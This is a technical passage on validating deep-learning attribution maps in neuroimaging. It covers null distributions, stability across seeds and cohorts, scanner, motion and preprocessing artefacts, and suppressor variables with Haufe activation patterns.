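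With a hundred regions instead of thousands of voxels, a researcher may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the regions reported. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/100. *Assortative mixing* used the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is valid however the tests depend on one another. For 100 regions, it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. If only one region is affected, its p-value must then be below 0.0001, which requires more than 10,000 null maps. Generating that many surrogate maps is practical, but retraining a network that many times rarely is.

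The correction for multiple comparisons has to include every test the researcher ran. Testing six attribution methods in 100 regions makes 600 tests, even if the paper reports only one method.

### Seeds, splits, architectures and cohorts

A map can beat all its null maps and still be the product of one lucky training run. Researchers can repeat the training in several ways, each of which varies something different:

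| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What could still produce the same map |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights, order of the scans | Accidents of the sample |
| Data split | Who is in the training set | Confounds within the cohort |
| Architecture | The design of the network | The same scans and attribution method |
| Cohort | The people and usually the scanners | Problems common to the field, such as head motion |

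Attribution maps often differ between random seeds even when accuracy doesn't. In the electrocardiogram study by Arends and colleagues, maps from networks trained on the same data with different starting weights typically correlated at only 0.41 to 0.65. Agreement varied most for Grad-CAM, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Regional summaries may be more stable. When Achara and colleagues retrained their image classifiers with different seeds, the correlations between models' regional rankings changed little.

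A confidence interval may leave out the variation between seeds. *AdaptAD* (2026), which presents a model that estimates the stage of Alzheimer's disease, divides each region's share of the attribution by its share of the brain's volume. In 76 correctly classified patients, this ratio was 2.82 for the lateral ventricles, with an interval of 2.70 to 2.94, and 1.74 for the hippocampus. The interval comes from resampling the participants after averaging each person's map over three seeds, so it reflects variation between participants but not how much the ratio would change with three new seeds. Treating a ratio of 1 as neutral also assumes an evenly spread map, the same lenient standard as 2pq / (p + q). A network trained on shuffled labels might also give the ventricles a ratio well above 1.

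High stability between seeds doesn't prove that a method's maps are good either. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a comparison of four attribution methods on identically trained Alzheimer's networks, in which LRP gave the most repeatable maps. But in Siegel and colleagues' tests with known regions, LRP often highlighted structures far from those regions. Guided backpropagation was also among the more repeatable methods, which is unsurprising because its maps hardly change even when the weights are random.

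Gotsopoulos and colleagues trained networks 1,000 times on the true labels and counted the runs in which each voxel passed its threshold. To estimate the count expected by chance, they trained a second set on shuffled labels. The resulting cut-off was too lenient, especially for maps of the network's weights. A likely explanation is that each shuffled run had its own false labels, so a chance pattern in one run would not be expected to recur in the next. The real runs all used the same labels, so a chance pattern in the sample could recur in every run. A fairer test would build the null distribution by retraining many times on one fixed shuffle, then doing the same for other shuffles.

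**Data splits.** Changing the training participants exposes some of those accidents. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* compared the maps from 20 repetitions, each with a different random sample of 10,000 training scans. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test than it seems because the training sets overlap. With five folds, any two have three-quarters of their participants in common. Splitting the cohort in half and training a network on each half avoids this overlap, but gives each network less data to learn from.

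Many studies change the seed and the split together. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* trained ten networks per data set in this way. This is fine for estimating the total variation, but if the maps disagree, readers can't tell whether the optimisation or the sample caused it. Fixing the split in some runs and the seed in others would separate the two.

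Kaestner and colleagues compared their three-dimensional network with a two-dimensional version that treated a scan's slices as separate channels. They made gradient maps for the held-out scans in ten runs of five-fold cross-validation and averaged them by atlas region. The two versions' regional scores correlated at 0.90 and were highest in the inner and lower temporal lobe, the cerebellum and structures near the midline.

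This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one detail of the design. However, the two networks were closely related, used the same scans with 10 mm of smoothing, and had maps made by the same method. Some of the 0.90 may arise because gradient maps of smoothed brains look similar whatever the network. Correlating the real maps with the shuffled network's maps would show how much.

**Cohorts.** Training a second classifier on data from another hospital is the hardest test to pass and the most informative, because it changes the people, the scanners and often how doctors made the diagnosis. It is also uncommon. Munroe and colleagues found that 62 of the 75 studies they reviewed hadn't tested the robustness of their explanations. In one study that had, attention maps from two cohorts correlated at 0.59. Whether that is high depends on how strongly unrelated maps would correlate.

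### Repeatability needs a null too

Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, measured exactly that for individual people. Their network predicted scores on two cognitive tests from functional MRI, using the strength of the connections between 200 brain areas. They grouped the areas into seven brain systems, deleted the connections of one system at a time, and recorded how much the prediction changed. This ranked the seven systems for each person. They then correlated the rankings in three ways:

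| Comparison | Average correlation, first test | Average correlation, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two visits by one person | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Visits by two different people | 0.46 | 0.47 |

A person's profile appears almost perfectly stable between the two halves of a scan and fairly stable between repeat visits, which are typically two years apart. Most of the stability between visits is shared across people, since rankings from different people already correlate at about 0.46. Rankings from the same person's repeat visits correlate only about 0.15 higher, but this difference exceeds chance, because none of 10,000 random pairings of different people reached the observed average.

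The part of each map specific to the person may be larger than it looks. Some people's brains could have changed in the two years between visits, and Bhat and colleagues didn't correct the scans for differences in scanning protocol. The network was also weak, explaining about 5% of the variation in one test score and 9% in the other, and may have responded mainly to broad patterns that most people share. The test design is still worth copying for structural scans. A claim that a map shows one patient's own pattern of disease needs evidence that the map matches the same patient's next scan better than it matches other patients' scans.

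### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging the maps of several training runs is the standard remedy for instability, and it works well against random variation. Write the map from run k as

mapₖ = true pattern + shared bias + random errorₖ

Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by √K. If single maps correlate at r, two independent averages of K maps should correlate at

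Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

With r = 0.41, the lower end of the range that Arends and colleagues found, two averages of ten maps should correlate at 0.87.

Averaging more runs reduces the random error but not the shared bias, so an artefact too small to notice in one map can become highly significant in the average. Suppose a method adds 0.02 to every voxel at the edge of the brain, and the random error in each map has a standard deviation of 0.05. The edge is then 0.4 standard deviations above zero in one map, 2 in an average of 25 maps, and 4 in an average of 100.

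The same is true of information that every network picks up from the same data. In Kaestner and colleagues' study, accuracy fell slightly, to 85.2%, when they corrected statistically for differences between the 12 sites. They note that the correction may have removed site effects that the network had been using. If so, all 50 of their trained networks could have used those effects, which would then show very clearly in the averaged map. An artefact can therefore be stable across seeds, splits and architectures, and sometimes across cohorts.

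### Seven networks for schizophrenia

The study by Jelitzki and colleagues, discussed earlier for its loose comparison with the schizophrenia literature, is also a useful test of agreement between architectures. They expected networks that had found real signs of the disorder to eventually converge on the same anatomy. They trained seven networks on 192 scans. All seven averaged well above 70% accuracy, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85, and their accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.89).

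The Grad-CAM maps were much less alike. Jelitzki and colleagues applied three plausibility checks. At least half of the attribution had to fall on the brain, with some leniency for the control group. The map's centre of mass, the average position of its attribution, had to be consistent from person to person. The centres also had to differ between patients and controls.

| Network | Earlier training | Result of the checks |
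|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | None | Rejected, too much attribution outside the brain |
| OhNet | None | Rejected, too much attribution outside the brain |
| Med3D | Mixed medical scans | Rejected, too much attribution outside the brain |
| RiekeNet | Alzheimer's MRI | Rejected, too much attribution outside the brain |
| Mixed Convolution | Video clips | Rejected, centres of the two groups too similar |
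| BrainID | Synthetic brain scans | Kept |
| ResNet18 | Video clips | Kept |

Four of the seven networks seemed to rely heavily on the area outside the brain, although the researchers had removed the skull from the images. Jelitzki and colleagues suggest that such networks may have memorised the data. The maps may also be inaccurate, since Grad-CAM is coarse and often missed the right region in Siegel and colleagues' tests.

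For each of the two remaining networks, they compared the maps of patients and controls at every voxel. They corrected the results with threshold-free cluster enhancement, which gives a voxel more weight if its neighbours also show a difference, and compares the scores with those from random regroupings of the participants. One large cluster remained significant for each network. The top 1% of voxels for each network lay within these clusters, and the two sets didn't overlap.

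The lack of shared voxels provides no evidence of agreement, but it isn't strong evidence of disagreement, because two sets this small would share few or no voxels by chance. The clusters reportedly had 100,743 and 342,354 voxels, so the top 1% were about 1,000 and 3,400. Two sets of those sizes would share about two voxels if scattered at random over a 128 × 128 × 128 grid, and two compact patches would usually share none.

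Jelitzki and colleagues then relaxed the threshold by taking the overlap of the two entire clusters and keeping its top 1%. This procedure gives a result whenever the clusters overlap. If both counts refer to the 128-voxel grid, two random sets of those sizes would share about 16,000 voxels, and the top 1% would contain some 160 to look up in an atlas. The overlap lay mostly in the right frontal lobe. Two regions there, the superior frontal gyrus and part of the inferior frontal gyrus, appeared in both networks' own lists and in the overlap. Their appearance in the overlap adds little evidence, because the overlap came from the same two maps.

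One of the cluster sizes can't be right as described. The paper gives the ResNet18 maps a size of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels, or 262,144 in total including the empty background, so a cluster of 342,354 voxels would be 31% larger than the whole image. Perhaps the researchers counted the voxels after enlarging the map to a finer grid, which they would have needed to compare the two networks. On the 128 × 128 × 128 grid, the cluster would fill about 16% of the image. Readers can't calculate how much overlap to expect by chance without knowing which grid the researchers used.

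A more basic problem is that the group comparison is circular. The third check kept networks whose maps differed in position between patients and controls, and the next step tested the same maps for differences between the two groups. This makes the significance of the clusters hard to interpret.

The two groups' maps also seem to highlight evidence for opposite classifications. Each network had a single output, so Jelitzki and colleagues made the control maps as "counterfactual" explanations. In the original Grad-CAM method, this means reversing the sign of the gradient. Because Grad-CAM then discards negative values, the patient and control versions of a map highlight different places even for the same scan. If Jelitzki and colleagues followed that method, the two groups' maps would differ greatly even if the patients' brains were no different from the controls'.

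Selecting networks by their maps also affects the claim of agreement. If the brain fills 40% of the image, requiring two maps to stay inside it makes their expected Dice 2.5 times as high, whatever the networks have learned. Jelitzki and colleagues checked the maps against the whole brain rather than a list of suspected regions, so they didn't select for frontal anatomy directly. But the five networks they rejected were about as accurate as the two they kept, and the rejected maps are part of the evidence on whether architectures converge. Leaving them out makes mostly divergent maps look like partial agreement.

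This study's result can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.90 in epilepsy because the methods differ too much. Kaestner and colleagues had six times as many scans and compared two closely related designs. They also averaged 50 training runs, whereas Jelitzki and colleagues used the best fold of each network. A high regional correlation is also much easier to reach than a high overlap between the top 1% of voxels. A comparable figure for schizophrenia would need regional scores from all seven networks, averaged over folds and seeds. The 21 correlations between pairs of networks could then be compared with the same 21 from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses.

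## Finding scanning, processing and sampling artefacts that look like anatomy

Artefacts that persist after retraining can come from how researchers recruited people, scanned them or processed the images. They are easy to mistake for disease because they often appear in the same places, such as along the cortex, around the ventricles and at the edge of the brain. No single test detects them all because they arise at different stages of a study.

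### Who took part

If patients are older than controls, a network can separate the groups by signs of ageing, such as large ventricles. A quick test for such confounds is to predict the diagnosis from age, sex and scanning site alone. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* (2018) did this with site. Some sites had mostly patients and others mostly controls, with a ratio of 6 to 28 in Oregon. A linear model given only the site predicted ADHD with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for models trained on MRI. For autism the figures were 55.0% and 64.3%. The paper calls the MRI accuracies "much higher", which is fair for autism but not for ADHD, where the gap is 1.4 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the ADHD models relied on site differences in the scans. One can check by testing them on equal numbers of patients and controls from each site, so that site doesn't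 predict diagnosis.

ADNI has the same imbalance. Tinauer and colleagues list the sites of the 3,269 scans from which they drew their sample. One site supplied 40 scans, all of patients, and another supplied 80, all of controls. Guessing "patient" at every site with a higher proportion of patients than the full set, and "control" at the others, would be right for about 70% of the scans in each group. That figure is optimistic, because the rule is fitted to the same scans it is tested on. Still, the network that Tinauer and colleagues trained on scans with the skull left in was only 71% accurate, and they matched their groups for age and sex but not for site.

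### The scanner

Scanners differ in contrast, noise and geometric distortion, which can alter measured anatomy. If one scanner shows less contrast between grey and white matter, software may place the boundary between them slightly too far in or out, and the cortex will look thicker or thinner. If most patients were scanned on that scanner, the difference looks like an effect of the disease.

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained networks to identify the site of a scan, using 1,880 scans from 41 sites that were originally collected for Parkinson's disease research. Accuracy on the test scans was 85%. When they divided the same scans at random into ten made-up sites, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance.

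They then replaced each scan with a log-Jacobian map, which records how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit the template and contains no brightness values. Accuracy was still 54%. SmoothGrad maps for this network highlighted the ventricles and the sulci, the grooves of the cortex. If they were labelled "Parkinson's disease", these maps could easily be mistaken for maps of atrophy. Some of the highlighted differences may be real atrophy, since the sites recruited people of different ages and at different stages of the disease. VBM uses the same Jacobian values to modulate its data, so a site effect in the warping can also affect the reference map.

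A classifier can identify a scan's site even at very low resolution. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank scans from six sites to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and gave them to a linear classifier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. Rahbar left the skull in and didn't align the scans, so head position may account for part of the site score. However, Souza and colleagues removed the skull and aligned the scans, and their network still identified most sites.

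The site label reflects both a centre's equipment and the people it recruited. In Rahbar's data, at least 95% of the site score remained after adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis, but people may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The cleanest way to separate equipment from recruitment is to scan the same people at several sites. Rahbar cites a study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this and found that equipment and recruitment differences were both about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders studied.

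### Head motion

Motion causes blur that can mimic thin cortex, and it also leaves faint ripples in the image that a network could use. Its effect is hard to check afterwards because an ordinary structural scan includes no record of movement. *Exploiting macro- and micro-structural brain changes for improved Parkinson's disease classification* (2024) reports inspecting every scan and excluding the visibly damaged ones, but acknowledges that subtler motion may have remained and couldn't be measured.

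If the session included functional MRI, which takes an image every few seconds, the shift between consecutive images gives an estimate of how much the person tends to move. The researcher can check, among the controls alone, whether people who moved more have more attribution in the suspicious region. The controls don't have the disease, so a correlation among them must come from motion or something that goes with it, such as age. The researcher can also repeat the whole comparison using only the people who moved least.

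### Skull removal

Skull removal leaves a sharp edge around the brain, and where that edge falls can depend on more than anatomy. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), an earlier paper from Tinauer's group, says the edge may reflect the skull-removal program's method, atrophy, or movements too slight to see in the image. It also cites evidence that these programs can be biased by the group of patients they are used on.

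Atrophy can cause this bias. In a healthy young brain the cortex lies close to the skull. As the brain shrinks, fluid fills the gap between it and the skull and the sulci widen, so the program has a different boundary to find. It may keep some of the fluid or cut off some of the thinned cortex. If the surface of a patient's brain has receded by 1 mm and the program removes another millimetre of tissue, the edge in the processed image moves by 2 mm, half because of the disease and half because of the program. Both shifts occur in the same place and are larger in patients, so an attribution map can't separate them.

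### Eight versions of the same scans

Tinauer and colleagues tested how much a network depends on this edge. They took 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They aligned all the scans to the standard brain and made eight versions of each, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version stayed in greyscale and the other three were black and white. The black-and-white versions showed a voxel as white if its brightness exceeded a cutoff, with a different cutoff for each version (13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter).

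For each version, they split the people into training, validation and test sets in ten ways and trained from three random starts for each split, for a total of 30 training sessions. They left out the sessions in which training failed. They later tested the networks on scans from their own centre in Graz, Austria. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Image | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, skull removed | Graz, with skull | Graz, skull removed |
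|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

Tinauer and colleagues compared the greyscale, skull-stripped network with the others on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in each session. Only 13 of the roughly 260 comparisons with the three black-and-white, skull-stripped versions showed a significant difference. Each test set had only about 54 people, too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but the averages also suggest that brain shape, including the edge of the mask, is enough to achieve nearly all of the greyscale network's accuracy.

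The LRP maps placed most of their relevance along tissue boundaries, but this is weaker evidence because LRP tends to favour sharp edges. The maps also differed more between networks than the accuracies did. Maps from the networks trained on black-and-white, skull-stripped images correlated with those from the greyscale network at 0.51 to 0.58, and the areas holding the top 10% of relevance had a Dice overlap of 0.26 to 0.29. Comparing maps from two greyscale networks with different random starts would show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation.

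The experiment doesn't show how much of the useful shape comes from atrophy and how much from the skull-removal program. One result favours atrophy, because the network was 78.0% accurate at the highest threshold when the skull was left in and no program had cut a brain outline into the images. At that threshold fluid is black and brain tissue is white, so enlarged ventricles and a shrunken hippocampus are visible. Shape includes some of the best-established signs of Alzheimer's disease, although Tinauer and colleagues call the reliance on it a shortcut.

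The Graz scans give some evidence that the skull-removal program contributed. The greyscale network trained with the skull did as well there as in ADNI, while the one trained without it lost nearly nine points, almost its entire lead. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull removal had introduced an offset in brain volume between the two data sets, and that this offset differed between patients and controls. They suggest that it explains the near-chance results of two of the black-and-white versions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same two thresholds also gave near-chance results with the skull left in. A difference in brightness between the scanners would move the black-and-white outlines in both cases. The Graz patients and controls came from two separate studies, so the difference in offset between them may partly reflect differences between the studies.

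A rise in accuracy after skull removal is therefore ambiguous. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2025) reports a rise from 78.2% to 82.0% for its MRI classifier and suggests that the skull had added noise, but a new and informative edge would also raise accuracy. One test is to apply a single fixed mask, drawn on the standard brain, to everyone's aligned scan. The outline is then identical for everyone and can't reveal the diagnosis, while a wide gap between the cortex and the mask remains visible. If the bright rim and the extra accuracy both disappear, the individual masks were probably responsible.

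### Alignment to the standard brain

Alignment software is least accurate around the ventricles and sulci, and large ventricles are harder to fit to a standard brain template than normal ones. Where the fit fails, the patient's scan has fluid where the template has tissue, which produces a thin bright band beside the ventricle in the attribution map. As with skull removal, the disease causes this error, which appears next to the anatomy the disease has changed.

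Alignment also blurs the scan, because the template's grid points rarely fall on the centres of the original voxels and the software has to average neighbouring values. The amount of blur depends on the scanner's resolution and the tilt of the head. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) trained classifiers to distinguish UK Biobank scans from those of another British study, Cam-CAN. The classifiers were highly accurate even on maps of tissue type, the kind of image VBM analyses. Stronger alignment made the scanner effects larger, which the paper tentatively attributes to this averaging.

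To test a highlighted region, the researcher can align the scans first by only shifting, rotating and scaling the whole head, then with full warping, and train a network on each set. Both networks' attribution maps should highlight an affected structure. If a band appears only after full warping, the warping probably caused it.

### Intensity scaling

The brightness of an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit, so researchers rescale each scan, often by dividing by the brightness of white matter. Suppose white matter has a value of 100 and grey matter 60 in controls, and a disease lowers white matter to 90 without affecting grey matter. After scaling, grey matter is 60/100 = 0.60 in controls and 60/90 = 0.67 in patients, so it looks 11% brighter in patients. The attribution map may then highlight the cortex even though the disease affects only white matter. Dividing by the brightness of grey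 matter instead would move the difference back to the white matter. If a highlight moves when the scaling changes, it can't by itself show which tissue is affected.

Better brightness scaling doesn't necessarily remove signs of the scanner either. Souza and colleagues also tried histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values of each scan to follow the same distribution as a reference image. The network still identified 85% of sites, the same as before, but the frontal lobe and parts of the background became less prominent in its maps. A suspicious region can therefore fade from a map even though the network still recognises the site just as well.

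### Several scans of one person

The 1,980 scans in the study by Tinauer and colleagues came from 360 people, an average of 5.5 each. Many seem to be near-duplicates, since ADNI often made an ordinary scan and a faster one at the same visit. Tinauer and colleagues kept all of a person's scans in the same set. If they had instead sent 70% of the scans to training at random, then for someone with five scans, the chance that a given test scan had at least one companion in the training set would have been

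1 − 0.3⁴ = 99%

The network could then have identified people by their cortical folds and ventricle shape, and its maps would have highlighted both, as a map of atrophy might.

Random labels can reveal whether scans of the same person are in both the training and test sets. The researcher randomly assigns each person one of two labels, uses it for all of that person's scans, and trains the network with the original data split. The network can predict these labels on the test scans only by recognising people it saw in training, so test accuracy clearly above 50% means the two sets share people.

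Processing can also leak information from the test scans into the training data, for example when a researcher estimates a correction for site effects from all the scans. *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* (2024) warns of circular reasoning in such corrections and points to a newer method that places the correction inside the training procedure. The autism study *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* avoided this leak by computing its brightness reference from the training scans alone.

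### Predicting the scanner from the same scans

A more direct check on a trained classifier is to test whether its internal features encode the scanner type. Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, trained a network to recognise Parkinson's disease in the same 1,880 scans and reached 74% accuracy. They then replaced the last layer, froze the others, and trained the new layer to predict scanner type, site or sex. Accuracy was 79% for scanner type (out of 19 types), 71% for site (out of 41) and 75% for sex. Because 65% of the test participants were men, guessing "male" every time would have given 65% accuracy for sex.

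A high site score doesn't prove that a network has learned the scanner instead of the disease. In Rahbar's results, an untrained network with random weights had a site score of 0.956, while the same design trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948. Information about the site passes through almost any network, whether or not the network uses it. Anyone who measures a site score should therefore repeat the measurement on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw scans.

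Souza, Winder and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between true and predicted diagnosis was mediated by site. The indirect effect was 1.50, about the same as the direct effect of 1.49. For the scanner, the indirect effect was 0.73 and the direct effect was 2.00. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the accuracies alone, but it isn't conclusive, because the estimates of site and diagnosis came from the same frozen features and would be related anyway.

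For a particular region, it helps to compare maps:

1. Train the same network design to predict the scanner, or the amount of head motion, using healthy controls only.
2. Map the same test scans with this network and with the diagnosis network.
3. Measure the overlap between the two maps, and compare it with the overlap between the scanner map and maps from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses.

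Using only controls keeps differences between patients and controls out of the scanner map. An overlap well above the null makes a region suspect but doesn't prove it's an artefact. For example, scanners may distort the temporal lobe, and Alzheimer's disease may also shrink it. A suspect region needs testing on data from a single scanner, where scanner differences can't explain a difference between patients and controls.

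### Matching and adjustment can remove the disease

The usual remedy for a known confound is to match the groups on it or to subtract its effect. Both can take real signal away. Suppose that a disease lowers the volume of a region by 1 standard deviation, that site A has 80% patients and site B has 20%, and that the scanners are identical. The site averages are then −0.8 and −0.2. Subtracting them, as a simple correction does, gives:

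| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at site A | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Patients at site B | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Controls at site A | 0 | +0.8 |
| Controls at site B | 0 | +0.2 |

With equal numbers of people at the two sites, patients now average −0.32 and controls +0.32, a difference of 0.64 instead of 1. Although the scanners didn't differ, the correction has removed more than a third of the disease effect.

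ComBat, a widely used correction, adjusts the average and spread of each measurement at each site. It can also estimate the effect of diagnosis at the same time and preserve it, which in this example would recover the full difference. But this requires the diagnosis of everyone being corrected, and a researcher can't supply that for test participants without revealing what the classifier is supposed to predict. If site A had only patients and site B only controls, no correction could separate the effect of the disease from that of the site.

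The choice of variables to match or adjust for matters as much as the method. *Towards accurate and unbiased imaging-based differentiation of Parkinson's disease* (2020) matched its groups for age, sex and head motion but not for cognitive ability, because cognitive problems are part of the diseases it studied and matching on them would have meant choosing unusual patients. Adjusting an Alzheimer's study for total brain volume would be a similar mistake, since the disease reduces that volume. Head size is safer because it doesn't change when the brain shrinks. In Parkinson's disease, motion degrades the scan but is also a symptom, so excluding people who moved may exclude the most severely affected.

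Rahbar also found that removing site information from a trained network's features did not harm its predictions of a single label, but made it worse at outlining brain structures voxel by voxel. An attribution map also depends on location, so a site correction may damage the map even if accuracy is unchanged.

### Holding out whole sites and changing the processing

Researchers can test for site shortcuts without having to name them by leaving an entire site out of training and measuring accuracy there. MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, a University of Michigan institute's account of the same Parkinson's project, describes how clinicians saw that the saliency maps highlighted regions matching known pathology and said they trusted the system. When the team then held back one site, accuracy dropped suddenly. The maps had looked plausible even though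 the network depended on something that didn't carry over to a new site.

Accuracy can drop at a new site for reasons other than reliance on artefacts, such as milder disease or image contrast absent from the training data. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* found that accuracy fell when classifiers trained at one site were tested at the other, and fell further when alignment had removed differences in brain size. Without this useful biological cue, the classifiers relied more on features that didn't transfer.

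Stable accuracy at new sites doesn't rule out every artefact either. The autism study trained and tested on different sites, and its maps still had a bright rim. The same skull-removal program had processed every site's scans, so holding out a site couldn't reveal an error made by that program.

To cover this gap, the researcher processes the original scans again with different software for skull removal, alignment and scaling, retrains the network, and compares the regional scores. Changing one step at a time takes longer but shows which step a region's score depends on. Neither approach rules out effects of motion or the scanner, because these are already in the original scans.

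### A shortcut in brain-signal recordings

*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these checks on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from scalp electrodes, using two public data sets of 85 and 54 people. An arrow on a screen told each person to imagine moving the left or right hand, and a network had to work out from the recording which hand the person was imagining moving. The shortcut was the brain's response to seeing the arrow, which occurs within a fraction of a second and can differ between left and right arrows.

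Trocellier and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on a window that began when the arrow appeared, and again on a window of the same length that began half a second later. Judged by accuracy alone, the earlier window was better. Including the arrow raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points in the first data set and 5.4 in the second, and the transformer's by 8.9 and 5.3.

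The attribution maps suggested otherwise. When the window included the arrow, the convolutional network's attribution in the first data set peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared. Two of the 27 electrodes, over the parietal lobes towards the back of the head, accounted for 30% of the total attribution. With the later window, attribution spread over the whole period and was strongest at the two electrodes over the areas that control hand movement. Three attribution methods gave similar results. In the second data set, the shift was in the same direction but less clear.

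The researchers had suspected the arrow from the start, so they did not find the shortcut through attribution alone. Attribution showed them when and where to look, and they then confirmed the suspicion with a separate analysis that used no network. They averaged the recordings around the time the arrow appeared and found that the early visual response differed between left and right trials. The difference was larger in the people whose accuracy had changed most between the two windows.

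This response is real brain activity, so a check for electrical noise or muscle movement would have missed it. It would still be useless to someone steering a wheelchair by imagined movement, because that person sees no arrow showing what to imagine.

Deleting the three highlighted parietal electrodes didn't remove the shortcut. The convolutional network was still more accurate with the arrow included (84.3%) than without it (75.1%), probably because electrical signals spread across the scalp to other electrodes. Only the later window removed the shortcut. Cropping a bright rim from a brain scan could fail in the same way if motion or the scanner caused the rim, since both affect the whole image.

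## Interpreting disagreement between the map and the region-based analysis

An attribution map that passes every check so far can still disagree with a sound region-based analysis, because the analysis tests each region by itself, while a network's use of a region depends on what the region adds to the rest of the scan. A region can add a lot even if it is unrelated to the diagnosis, or add nothing even if it is closely related.

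In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) argue that a model may not use all the information in functional MRI data. Comparing its map with a reference also assumes that the reference contains all the information in the data. A region that appears only in the map or only in the reference is therefore not necessarily an error.

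### A region that helps without being affected

Suppose a researcher has two measurements of each person. The volume of the hippocampus, x₁, depends on the disease, s, and on head size, d. The volume of a region that the disease spares, x₂, depends only on head size:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose the target is s, the hippocampal measurement is x₁ = s + d, and the measurement of a spared region is x₂ = d, where d is the effect of head size. Let s and d be independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The hippocampus alone explains only half of the variance in s, because head size also affects its measurement. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the perfect model has the weights (1, −1), and a map of those weights shows both regions as equally bright. But x₂ is uncorrelated with s, so a region-based analysis would correctly find nothing in the spared region, however many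 people took part. The spared region is a suppressor, because it improves the prediction only by removing the effect of head size. The corrected labels in Siegel and colleagues' benchmark could not rule out suppressors.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same example with a heartbeat as the nuisance. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. In a second example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, and both weights are positive. The informative channel correlates with the label at 0.83 and the uninformative one at 0.04, but their best combination reaches 0.92. So neither the size nor the sign of a weight can identify a suppressor.

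More elaborate attribution methods have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the scores that popular explainable AI (XAI) methods give in a two-variable problem of this kind. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever it shares noise with the informative variable.

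Removal tests don't expose the suppressor either. Setting x₂ to zero changes the model's output from s to s + d, which raises the average squared error from 0 to 1. If the researcher removes x₂ and trains a new model, the best possible model is x₁/2, with an error of 0.5. Both tests correctly show that the suppressor matters for the model's accuracy. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) therefore object to using such tests as evidence that a map has found the right features.

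### From weights to patterns

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper offers a way to get from the weights to the regions that contain the signal. The idea is to turn the model around. Instead of predicting the signal from the regions, one describes each region as a multiple of the predicted signal plus noise:

xᵢ = aᵢŝ + noiseᵢ

Here ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the model's output, and aᵢ shows how strongly the signal appears in region i. If the noise is uncorrelated with ŝ, taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives

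Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) = aᵢ × Var(ŝ)

Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the regions, the covariances on the left, for all regions together, equal Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the regions. The result, called the activation pattern, is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The model's output is s, with a variance of 1. With the weights (1, −1),

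a₁ = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 1

a₂ = (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the spared region. It would be the same if s and d had other variances, as long as they were independent. If they were correlated at 0.2, the pattern would be (1.2, 0.2), which would also be correct because x₂ would then be related to the target.

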